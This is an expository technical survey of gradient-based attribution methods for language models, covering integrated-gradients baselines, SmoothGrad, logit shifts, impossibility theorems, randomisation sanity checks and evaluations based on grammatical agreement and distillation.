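The score of 1 in the saturation example depends on using a baseline of 0. A baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. Integrated gradients always compares the input with a baseline, which the user has to choose.

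A black image is a natural baseline for photographs. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. They conceded that this isn't a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero would represent a word with no importance. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), integrated gradients produced no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and the researchers suspected that the zero baseline was the cause.

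Zero also has no special meaning if the origin of the embedding space is arbitrary. Suppose the score is S = x and the input is x = 1. Gradient × input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give 1. If we shift every input to u = x − 1 and the network adds the 1 back, then S = u + 1. The predictions and the slope are unchanged, but u is 0, so both methods now give 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one network and from −1 to 0 in the other. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image in each network's own pixel range. By the same reasoning, the embedding of an actual token should be a safer baseline than a vector of zeros, because it would shift with the other embeddings.

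The usual candidates are the padding token, which fills out short sentences in a batch, and the mask token, which stands for hidden words when models such as BERT learn to fill in gaps. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some word by accident, while training should leave the mask about equally close to every word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested both against the advice that a model's output at the baseline should be near zero:

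| Maximum length in tokens | Output with mask tokens | Output with padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

The mask does much better on longer inputs, though neither token is neutral on very short ones.

This doesn't help much with models that generate text from left to right, because they generally have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. A user can still compute integrated gradients for them, but it is hard to say what the scores are relative to.

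### Noise and SmoothGrad

A slope can also mislead because it changes too quickly from one point to the next. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so its graph is almost a straight line. But its slope is 1 + cos(100x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.0314. A gradient heatmap would therefore shade the input strongly at the first point and leave it blank at the second, even though the output is nearly the same at both.

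Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar fluctuations in an image classifier. They moved in a straight line from one photograph to another that looked identical. The classifier was right at every step, but the derivatives for the three colours of a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ gradient at (x + gₖ)

where each of the *n* vectors gₖ contains random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the example, with σ = 0.05, the average approaches 1 as *n* grows, wherever x is. Fifty noisy copies give a typical error of about 0.1, and it takes 5,000 to reduce the error to 0.01. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement in their pictures beyond 50 copies, which cost 50 forward and backward passes.

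A squared-gradient score should average the gradients before squaring, which gives 1 in the example. Squaring each gradient before averaging gives 1.5, because the fluctuations no longer cancel.

The noise level, like the baseline, has to be chosen by judgment. With σ = 0.001, the average slope at x = 0 is still about 1.99, because the noise is too small to reach the next ripple. Too much noise brings in slopes from places where the model behaves differently. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Even at these levels, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some copies have pixels outside the valid range, which add noise of their own to the map. With text, almost every noisy copy falls between the vectors of real words.

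SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input onto the sloping part of the function only about 2% of the time, so the average slope is about 0.02.

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is also purely visual. The researchers inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients. They recognised that the network might use the scattered pixels in a raw map, in which case smoothing would remove correct information. A clean map is more plausible, but this is little evidence that it is more faithful.

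### Shared shifts of the logits

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a ripple like the one above to show that two models with nearly equal losses can have very different loss gradients. The paper's main objection, though, is to the gradient of a logit, and that objection applies even without noise.

Suppose a model chooses between two words with logits 2x and x. Subtracting 2x from both gives a second model with logits 0 and −x. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the first word has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) in both models. Subtracting 5x from the original logits gives a third model with the same predictions.

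| Logits | Slope of first logit | Slope of logit difference | Slope of first word's probability at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x and x | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 and −x | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −3x and −4x | −3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The gradient of the first logit can thus be positive, zero or negative in models that make identical predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret generalize this by adding the same function g(x), which can be any function, to every logit. This changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g but leaves the probabilities and the loss the same. Training to lower the loss therefore doesn't directly favor one g over another. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise shows that models with identical outputs near an input can have very different logit maps.

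Yet logit maps of real classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because *e* raised to a logit behaves a little like an estimate of how common an input is within the class. The logit's gradient would then describe what typical members of the class look like, rather than how the network tells one class from another. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that either improved or worsened this implicit estimate.

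The network with the worsened estimate had the noisiest maps, and its gradients were the worst guide to which pixels could be removed without harming accuracy. But it classified 74.87% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.20% for the network with the improved estimate and 78.01% for an ordinary one. So a network can classify better than another and still have worse gradient maps. I find this more troubling than the algebra, which shows only that a harmful shift is possible.

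The difference between two logits is safer to differentiate than either logit alone, because g cancels. The shift doesn't affect the probability or the loss either, but both saturate when the model is confident. If the first word is the correct one, the slope of the loss in the example is −0.5 at x = 0 and only −0.007 at x = 5. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that such small gradients are easily lost in noise. The slope of the logit difference stays at 1, but the user has to name a second word, as contrastive scores require, and the result applies only to that pair. The loss is a reasonable choice for comparing a word with all its alternatives at once, provided the user doesn't compare raw gradient sizes across predictions.

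The same problem affects deletion tests. If a researcher removes words and records the fall in a logit, part of the fall may come from g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### From small nudges to word swaps

Saturation and noise concern the shape of the function, but text adds another difficulty because words can't change by small amounts. Let a word's embedding be a single number e, and let f(e) = e². One word sits at e = 1 and another at e = −1. The slope at e = 1 is 2, so the first-order formula predicts that moving to 1.01 would raise f by 0.02, close to the actual increase of 0.0201. Replacing the first word with the second changes e by −2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−2) = −4, but the actual change is 0 because both words give f = 1.

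Gradient × input is 2 for the first word, although setting its embedding to zero lowers f by only 1. Integrated gradients correctly gives 1 with a baseline of zero and 0 with the other word as the baseline. If only one word changes, completeness guarantees that the word's total is correct, however f behaves between the baseline and the input. In a sentence, however, all the words change together, and how the total is divided among them depends on how the model responds to embeddings partway between the baseline and the actual words, which it never saw in training.

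Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue that explanations of language models shouldn't rely on gradients at all. Any point in the embedding space that doesn't correspond to a token has zero probability of occurring as an input, so they argue that the model's behaviour there need not be related to its decisions on real text.

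I think this argument shows only that gradients aren't guaranteed to work for text. The plain gradient is measured at the real sentence, and a model may be smooth enough for its slope there to predict the effect of many word swaps fairly well. The e² example shows that the prediction can be badly wrong, but we need experiments to find out how often this happens in a trained model.

Harbecke and Alt apply the same standard to deletion. A classifier might label any ungrammatical text negative. It would correctly label "It's a masterpiece." positive, but deleting almost any word would flip the label, making almost every word look important. Deleting a word from a negative review would leave the label unchanged, so no word would look important there. The test would measure the model's response to grammar rather than its grasp of sentiment.

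They propose replacing each word with alternatives that a language model considers likely in that position:

score(word) = f(sentence) − Σ_w p(w | other words) × f(sentence with w in its place)

For the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the replacement method drew 100 replacements for "forced". With "cold", the classifier still gave the negative label a probability of about 1, but with "beautiful" that probability fell to 0.00014. The replacement method therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and the gradient methods all gave it little weight.

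This takes many forward passes per word, and some replacements are grammatical but make no sense for the task. The method also gives low scores to predictable words. If the language model is 90% sure of the original word, the unchanged sentence gets 90% of the weight in the sum. Even if every other replacement lowered the label's probability from 1 to 0, the word would score only 0.1.

On film reviews, the average correlation with the replacement scores was 0.52 for deletion, 0.35 for integrated gradients, 0.30 for absolute gradients and 0.02 for gradient × input. Harbecke and Alt take the low correlations as a sign that ignoring the discrete nature of text may be a problem. The correlations show that the methods disagree, but not which answers are right.

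*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that passes through real words. But Enguehard found that the new path did worse than the straight one in most comparisons when the baseline was the mask token, which casts some doubt on the idea that blended embeddings are the main problem.

Enguehard's alternative moves one word at a time from the mask token to its true embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It beat ordinary integrated gradients in most of the tests, but it multiplies the running time by the number of words. Explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 long film reviews took about five days.

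There is a much cheaper way to get nearly the same scores. By completeness, a word's total before the final rescaling is

f(sentence) − f(sentence with that word masked)

which takes one forward pass for the intact sentence and one more for each word, with no gradients at all. After adding up the dimensions, Enguehard's method is therefore occlusion with a mask token, apart from the rescaling and the small error in approximating the integral. It is not surprising that it did well, because the tests also masked words.

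### What completeness can't show

Integrated gradients handles saturation by ignoring what happens at the input itself. That is also a weakness, as we can see by comparing three functions that all equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Integrated gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 |
| Rises steadily | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls | −0.5 | 1 |

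Someone who wants to know whether raising x slightly above 2 would raise the output can learn nothing from a score of 1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. *Complete* means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline, or its average output across the baselines if there are several. *Linear* means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of present and absent inputs, satisfy both conditions.

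The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user looks at the score for one input and guesses which of any two ways the model responds near that input's current value, such as rising or falling. Let *a* be the lowest probability of a correct guess among all models that rise, and *b* the lowest among all that fall. By the theorem, a + b ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives a = b = 0.5, so the score has no guaranteed advantage over a coin toss. The proof constructs, for any score and any local behaviour, a model that has both. It can do this by changing the model between the neighbourhood and the baseline, as the three functions do between 0 and 1.

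This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be informative for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of which were tables of numbers, three images and none text. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to an input and in which direction to change that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method was much better than chance on the images.

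The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Gradient × input isn't complete in general either. In the e² example, its score is 2 for a change of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes inputs that affect the output from inputs that don't. It separates all three functions in the table. But the guarantee holds only where the straight-line approximation does, and a word swap may be far too large a change for that.

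The gradient is informative about tiny changes, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference from one chosen baseline, so neither kind of score is simply better. A question about some other change may need a different approach. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing any of ten inputs by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect over 90% of the time, provided the output can't change faster than the input.

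Running the model on each replacement is often more practical for text than it sounds, because a word has a finite number of possible replacements. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 9,999 extra runs would test every swap at one position. Checking only whether "his" or "her" makes a difference takes one extra run.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another negative result of this kind, a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

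### Randomising the weights

The theorem favours plain gradients in one respect, and so does a well-known set of experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

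Plain gradients passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during back-propagation, failed. Its maps were sharp and attractive but barely changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without a trained model.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. To the eye, their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation, although the signs were scrambled almost immediately. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take an input of (0, 0.1, 5):

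| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (2, −1, 1) | (0, −0.1, 5) |
| Random network | (−1, 2, −1.5) | (0, 0.2, −7.5) |

Two of the signs have flipped, but the order of the absolute values is the same, because the size of each product depends mostly on the input. A heatmap that ignores signs would therefore look nearly unchanged. With text, words with large embeddings could stand out even if the model had learned nothing, which is a good reason to keep the signs.

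Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that assigned every word a new random number would pass easily, because its map would be completely different each time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random maps score nearly as well as possible under a common measure of image similarity. Plain gradients may do well partly because the gradients of deep networks resemble noise. When the researchers blurred parts of the image in order of score, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients.

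They also argue that randomising only the upper layers of a network should leave part of a faithful map intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. A method whose map changes completely is therefore given credit for a mistake.

Even a method that depends on the weights can give a misleading answer. The gradient of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) would change if random numbers replaced the constants, but with the original constants it is 0 at x = 2.

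The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained a network to classify only one of several objects placed in an image. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network, so it passed the sanity check, as did plain gradients. Unlike a test with random weights, this design lets researchers know in advance which part of the input should matter.

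## Testing gradient scores on grammatical agreement

Researchers can use grammar to know in advance which word in an ordinary sentence should matter. In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural verb "are" agrees with "children", not with the nearer noun "telescope". If a network predicts a plural verb after reading only "the children with the telescope", a good explanation of that prediction should rank "children" above "telescope". The test uses intact sentences, so it avoids the strange inputs that make deletion results hard to interpret.

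In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) turned this idea into an automatic test. They cut English Wikipedia sentences off just before the verb and trained four small recurrent networks to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The networks were a GRU, an LSTM and quasi-recurrent versions of both, which replace much of the step-by-step computation with a filter over a few neighbouring words. All four were right at least 98.5% of the time.

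The researchers then checked the highest-scoring word under each explanation method against two rules. If the prediction was correct, the top word should be the subject. In every case, the top word should be a noun of the predicted number. So if a network wrongly predicts a singular verb after "the children with the telescope", the top word should be "telescope", the likely cause of the mistake.

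### Results on small recurrent networks

Agreement often depends on a distant word, so Poerner and colleagues added a test for tasks where a few local words are enough. They shuffled sentences from restaurant and shop reviews, or from newsgroup posts, joined them ten at a time and had a classifier label each hybrid document. The highest-scoring word should come from a source document that has the predicted label. They preferred this to human annotation because people may not know what a classifier has learned. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. The name is therefore a useful clue for a classifier, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

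The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method passed when explaining an LSTM.

| Method | Top word is the subject | Top word is a noun of the predicted number (prediction right) | Same (prediction wrong) | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 63 | 73 | 19 | 67 | 25 |
| Gradient × input | 73 | 81 | 46 | 81 | 59 |
| Integrated gradients | 78 | 83 | 46 | 85 | 60 |
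| LRP | 86 | 91 | 52 | 91 | 79 |
| DeepLIFT | 85 | 90 | 52 | 94 | 78 |
| LIMSSE | 67 | 82 | 55 | 93 | 83 |
| Random word | 27 | 33 | 12 | 70 | 22 |
| Word just before the verb | 66 | 76 | 25 | – | – |

DeepLIFT resembles LRP but distributes the difference between the class score and its value on a baseline input. LIMSSE runs the network on 3,000 random fragments of the text, each between one and six words long, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the words present.

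The gradient norm did worse than always choosing the word just before the verb. On the quasi-recurrent LSTM it found the subject only 19% of the time, which is below chance. The squared-gradient score would do just as badly, because squaring the norm doesn't change which word ranks highest. Poerner and colleagues attribute the poor results to the norm's lack of a sign. That probably explains part of them, but many sentences contain no noun of the wrong number that could outrank the subject, so it is hard to see how the missing sign alone could push accuracy below chance.

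Gradient × input was clearly better, and integrated gradients usually improved on it. For the GRU, integrated gradients found the subject 90% of the time, as often as LRP did. LIMSSE did very well on hybrid documents but poorly on agreement, as expected from its design, because a six-word fragment can't reveal a dependency between words ten words apart.

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the subject isn't always the only evidence for the verb's number. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that a plural verb will follow, but the test counts highlighting it as a miss. They advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously but argue that comparisons between methods are still valid. This is true only if such exceptions lower all methods' scores about equally. A method that correctly highlighted "few" would score lower than one that didn't.

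### Moving the test to full language models

Those networks had 50 hidden units and had learned only to tell singular from plural. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to three much larger models trained to predict words on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models were a three-layer LSTM, a four-layer quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), and a 16-layer transformer, each with between 154 and 247 million parameters.

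The researchers divided the relevant nouns before the verb into *cues*, which share the correct verb's number, and *attractors*, which don't. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", followed by "are", the cue is "companies" and the attractors are "U.S." and "Europe". A method passes the test if, among these nouns, it gives the highest score to a cue when the model predicts the right number and to an attractor when the model predicts the wrong one. Because the test ignores all other words, it is easier to pass by chance than the earlier one.

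They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Agreement | Cases | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Verb and noun number | 1,448 | Natural sentences |
| Syneval | Verb and noun number | 6,280 | Templates, such as "the consultant that loves the parents" |
| CoNLL | Pronoun and gender | 586 | Natural documents, often several hundred words long |
| Winobias | Pronoun and gender | 1,000 | Templates, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because" |

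Every case contains at least one attractor. In the Penn Treebank set, the subject also never comes directly before the verb, which removes the easiest sentences. The Winobias sentences allow either pronoun, so the researchers arbitrarily treated the feminine one as expected.

A language model's prediction of the next word depends on more than grammar. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" determines the choice between "vote" and "votes", but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". A heatmap for "vote" could correctly highlight both. To isolate agreement, Ding and Koehn replaced the output layer, which scores the whole vocabulary, with one trained to choose only between singular and plural, or between masculine and feminine. They kept all the other parameters fixed.

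### How often the right noun came first

Ding and Koehn tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies, and integrated gradients with 100 steps. For all three, they used gradient × input to reduce each word's vector to one number, so the results below don't cover squared gradients. The figures are the percentage of cases the score passed.

| Model | Score | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
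|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 45 | 30 | 29 | 40 |
| | SmoothGrad | 78 | 95 | 80 | 98 |
| | Integrated gradients | 82 | 89 | 59 | 88 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 46 | 51 | 67 | 24 |
| | SmoothGrad | 58 | 71 | 50 | 79 |
| | Integrated gradients | 70 | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 55 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
| | SmoothGrad | 84 | 90 | 96 | 99 |
| | Integrated gradients | 73 | 85 | 83 | 81 |

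(The QRNN's 67% on CoNLL is probably a misprint, since the separate results for right and wrong predictions imply 61%.)

Random scores would pass about 53% of the time on the Penn Treebank, so the plain gradient was no better than chance for the transformer and worse than chance for the LSTM. Results on the template datasets suggest that the scores contain information about the right noun, but often with the wrong sign. Each sentence in these datasets has one cue and one attractor, so reversing the sign of every score swaps passes and failures. The LSTM's 30% on Syneval would become 70%, and the QRNN's 24% on Winobias would become 76%. A local slope can be negative even when the word has raised the output overall. Averaging over a path or over nearby points can correct the sign, and usually did in these models.

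SmoothGrad was best for the transformer on every dataset, but for the QRNN it did worse than integrated gradients on three of the four. On the long CoNLL documents, the LSTM and the transformer predicted the pronoun's gender about equally well (73% and 76%), but integrated gradients passed 59% of the time for the LSTM and 83% for the transformer. Ding and Koehn suspect this is because gradients fade as they travel back through a recurrent network. But SmoothGrad passed 80% of the time for the same LSTM, which suggests that fading isn't the whole explanation.

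### What happened with the gradient norm

A footnote in the paper gives much worse results as the reason for leaving out the gradient norm. The appendix is less clear-cut. On the Penn Treebank, the pass rates were:

| Model | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain | 45% | 68% |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 78% | 54% |
| Transformer | Plain | 55% | 60% |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 84% | 59% |

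With SmoothGrad, the norm did 24 or 25 points worse than gradient × input, but with the plain gradient it did better, by 23 points for the LSTM and 5 for the transformer. On the other three datasets, the plain gradient norm also beat plain gradient × input for the LSTM but lost to it for the transformer. This study therefore doesn't show that gradient × input is the better choice when only one backward pass is possible.

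The gradient norm is still questionable here because it gives identical heatmaps for "singular" and "plural", while the test requires the top noun to change with the prediction. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore exact opposites and have the same length.

The norm may also favour nearby words. On Syneval, the LSTM's plain norm passed in 47% of cases when the prediction was right and 90% when it was wrong. Always choosing the nearest noun would have passed in 14% and 86%, respectively. Recurrent networks tend to have larger gradients for recent words, which would produce this kind of imbalance.

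### Consistency under word substitution and distillation

A heatmap that passes the agreement test matches a grammarian's expectations, which Ding and Koehn classify as plausibility. To test faithfulness, they followed a proposal by Jacovi and Goldberg and checked whether the scores stay the same after a change that shouldn't affect how the model decides.

One such change replaces nouns with others of the same number or gender. "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and the model should predict "she" in the same way. The researchers computed the Pearson correlation between the word scores for the two sentences, which is 1 if one set of scores is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They used only the template datasets, where safe substitutions are easy to generate.

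The other change replaces the model with a distilled copy, a smaller network trained to imitate its predictions. The LSTM and QRNN copies each have one fewer layer than the originals. The transformer copy has 4 layers instead of 16 and 61% fewer parameters. The table gives average correlations for explanations of the expected answer.

| Model | Score | New nouns, Syneval | New nouns, Winobias | Distilled copy, Penn Treebank |
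|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| QRNN | Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

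Methods that find the right noun don't always give consistent scores. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed 78% of the Penn Treebank cases, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with its scores for the distilled copy. A method that always shaded only the last word would be uninformative, yet it would get a correlation of 1 whenever the number of words stayed the same. Ding and Koehn therefore trust a method's scores only if it does well on both kinds of test, and SmoothGrad on the transformer came closest to doing so.

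Small changes to a model could have large effects on the results. Removing one of the QRNN's four layers raised the share of Syneval cases that integrated gradients passed from 80% to 98%. The researchers also trained about 20 smaller transformers with different depths, widths and numbers of attention heads, and found no reliable pattern in which of them had better explanations. They advise running checks like these on the exact model one wants to explain before drawing conclusions from its heatmaps, rather than assuming that results carry over from a similar model. This seems right, and it also applies to the recommendation of SmoothGrad.

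### Whether the subject really decided the verb

Ding and Koehn give an example that raises doubts about their answer key. After "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a distilled transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three methods gave the highest score to the other singular noun, "recovery". The case counts as a pass because "recovery" has the right number. It would fail under a stricter rule that the top word must be the subject, but neither rule takes into account which noun the model used.

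The model may well have used "recovery". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) finds that transformers are subject to agreement attraction, the human tendency to match a verb to the wrong noun. When the subject was singular, such as "slogan", a plural noun between it and the verb made an ungrammatical plural verb less surprising by an estimated 2.4 bits, or about five times as probable. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which nouns that agree with the subject also affected models, increasing their confidence in the verb form. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule.

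Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show how differently a network and a person can reach an answer. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time. A faithful heatmap for those answers might well highlight nothing in the question.

The gender datasets have a related problem. On Winobias, the transformer chose the masculine pronoun in 78% of cases, although every sentence contains one man and one woman. Many of these choices could come from a general preference for "he" rather than from either noun. Even then, an explanation passes the test only if it scores the word for the man above the word for the woman.

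Researchers can reduce this problem by checking, without gradients, which noun the model treats as the subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) uses pairs of words that could follow the verb, where one word fits the true subject better and the other fits a distracting noun better. It compares the model's preference between the two words with its preference in sentences that contain only one of the nouns. A result of 1 means the model behaves as if the true subject were the only noun, and a result near 0 means it behaves as if the distractor were the only noun. The agreement test would be fairer if it used only sentences where this measure is close to 1.

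Another option is to train a model whose mechanism is known. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on template sentences with a single subject and up to three attractors. All were over 99% accurate. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the last layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. This shows that those three models take the verb's number from the subject, so a heatmap that ranks an attractor first is wrong. The fourth model also sent some of the information through the first layer, so each model needs to be checked individually, even when the designs are identical.

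The new output layer needs a similar check. It learns to predict number from whatever information in the last hidden vector works best, but the original layer may have used different information to choose between "is" and "are". The heatmap therefore explains the modified model and may not explain the original. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two verb forms' logits also isolates agreement, and it leaves the original model intact.

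### Whether a distilled copy decides in the same way

The consistency tests assume that the model's way of deciding has stayed the same, so an inconsistent score could accurately reflect a real change. Ju and colleagues name Ding and Koehn's study among those open to this objection. To test the objection, they built a sentiment classifier that first selects 20% of the words and then sees only those. They searched for near-synonyms that would change the selection but not the predicted label. For 32% of the sentences, they could replace 10% of the words and leave no overlap between the old and new selections, which meant the model had used different evidence to reach the same answer.

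However, they were searching for the worst case, while Ding and Koehn used ordinary substitutions and averaged the results. "Nun" and "woman" are less likely to change how a model reaches its prediction than words chosen for that purpose.

The objection is stronger for distillation. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that distilled image classifiers can make very different predictions from the original even when they have the capacity to match it. Ding and Koehn's distilled transformer also predicted text worse than the original, with a perplexity of 24.9 against 18.0.

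Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a distilled copy with half as many layers. In the copy, some of GPT-2's components were reorganised, others were merged and some were missing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested the same two models and found that in sentences of the form "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 ranked the right name higher 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. On a task about the end dates of events, DistilGPT-2 did nearly as well as GPT-2, and a component in GPT-2's tenth layer had a close match in DistilGPT-2's fifth.

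A faithful score should hardly change if a mechanism has only moved to another layer, because the same input words can still matter, but it should change if the mechanism is gone. Researchers could therefore restrict the consistency test to tasks where they can show that the copy uses the same words.

For the same sentences, the correlation between the two transformers' scores was 0.16 using the plain gradient and 0.58 using SmoothGrad. If the 0.16 were due only to a difference in how the models make predictions, SmoothGrad's correlation should also have been low, unless its averaging over noise hid that difference. It might have, because averaging can blur real differences between models as well as random ones. But it seems more likely that much of the plain gradient's inconsistency comes from the gradient itself.

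### Larger transformers

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the agreement test on newer models with about 28,600 natural sentences. Each sentence has at least one noun between the subject and the verb whose number differs from the subject's. They did not change the output layer, and they explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only correct predictions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

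| Score | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient norm | 78 | 59 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
| Gradient × input | 29 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| LRP | 69 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| AttnLRP | 78 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |

The gradient norm row gives the better of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. The gradient norm easily beat gradient × input on BERT and GPT-2, the opposite of what Poerner and colleagues found on small recurrent networks. On the two Llama models, neither score was much better than chance, although the models chose the right verb over 95% of the time. Arras and colleagues left out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because both require settings that a user can't tune without a known answer, so they did not test whether SmoothGrad would do as well here as it did on Ding and Koehn's transformer.

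AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes relevance through the attention weights. The researchers prove that it amounts to gradient × input with a few changes to the backward pass, so it takes about the same amount of compute. Where the network multiplies two signals, AttnLRP gives each half the relevance, which prevents the double counting that gradient × input produces for a gate and its signal.

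AttnLRP also changes how the gradient is computed through normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales each vector to a standard size. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the score is the first entry, 0.6. Rescaling the original vector, say to (6, 8), doesn't change the score, so the slope along the vector's own direction is zero. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and gradient × input is 0.128 × 3 − 0.096 × 4 = 0, even though the score comes entirely from this vector. AttnLRP treats the length as a constant, which makes the gradient (0.2, 0) and the product 0.6, the whole score. A real transformer also has connections that bypass the normalisation, so the cancellation is incomplete, but it probably contributes to the poor results for gradient × input.

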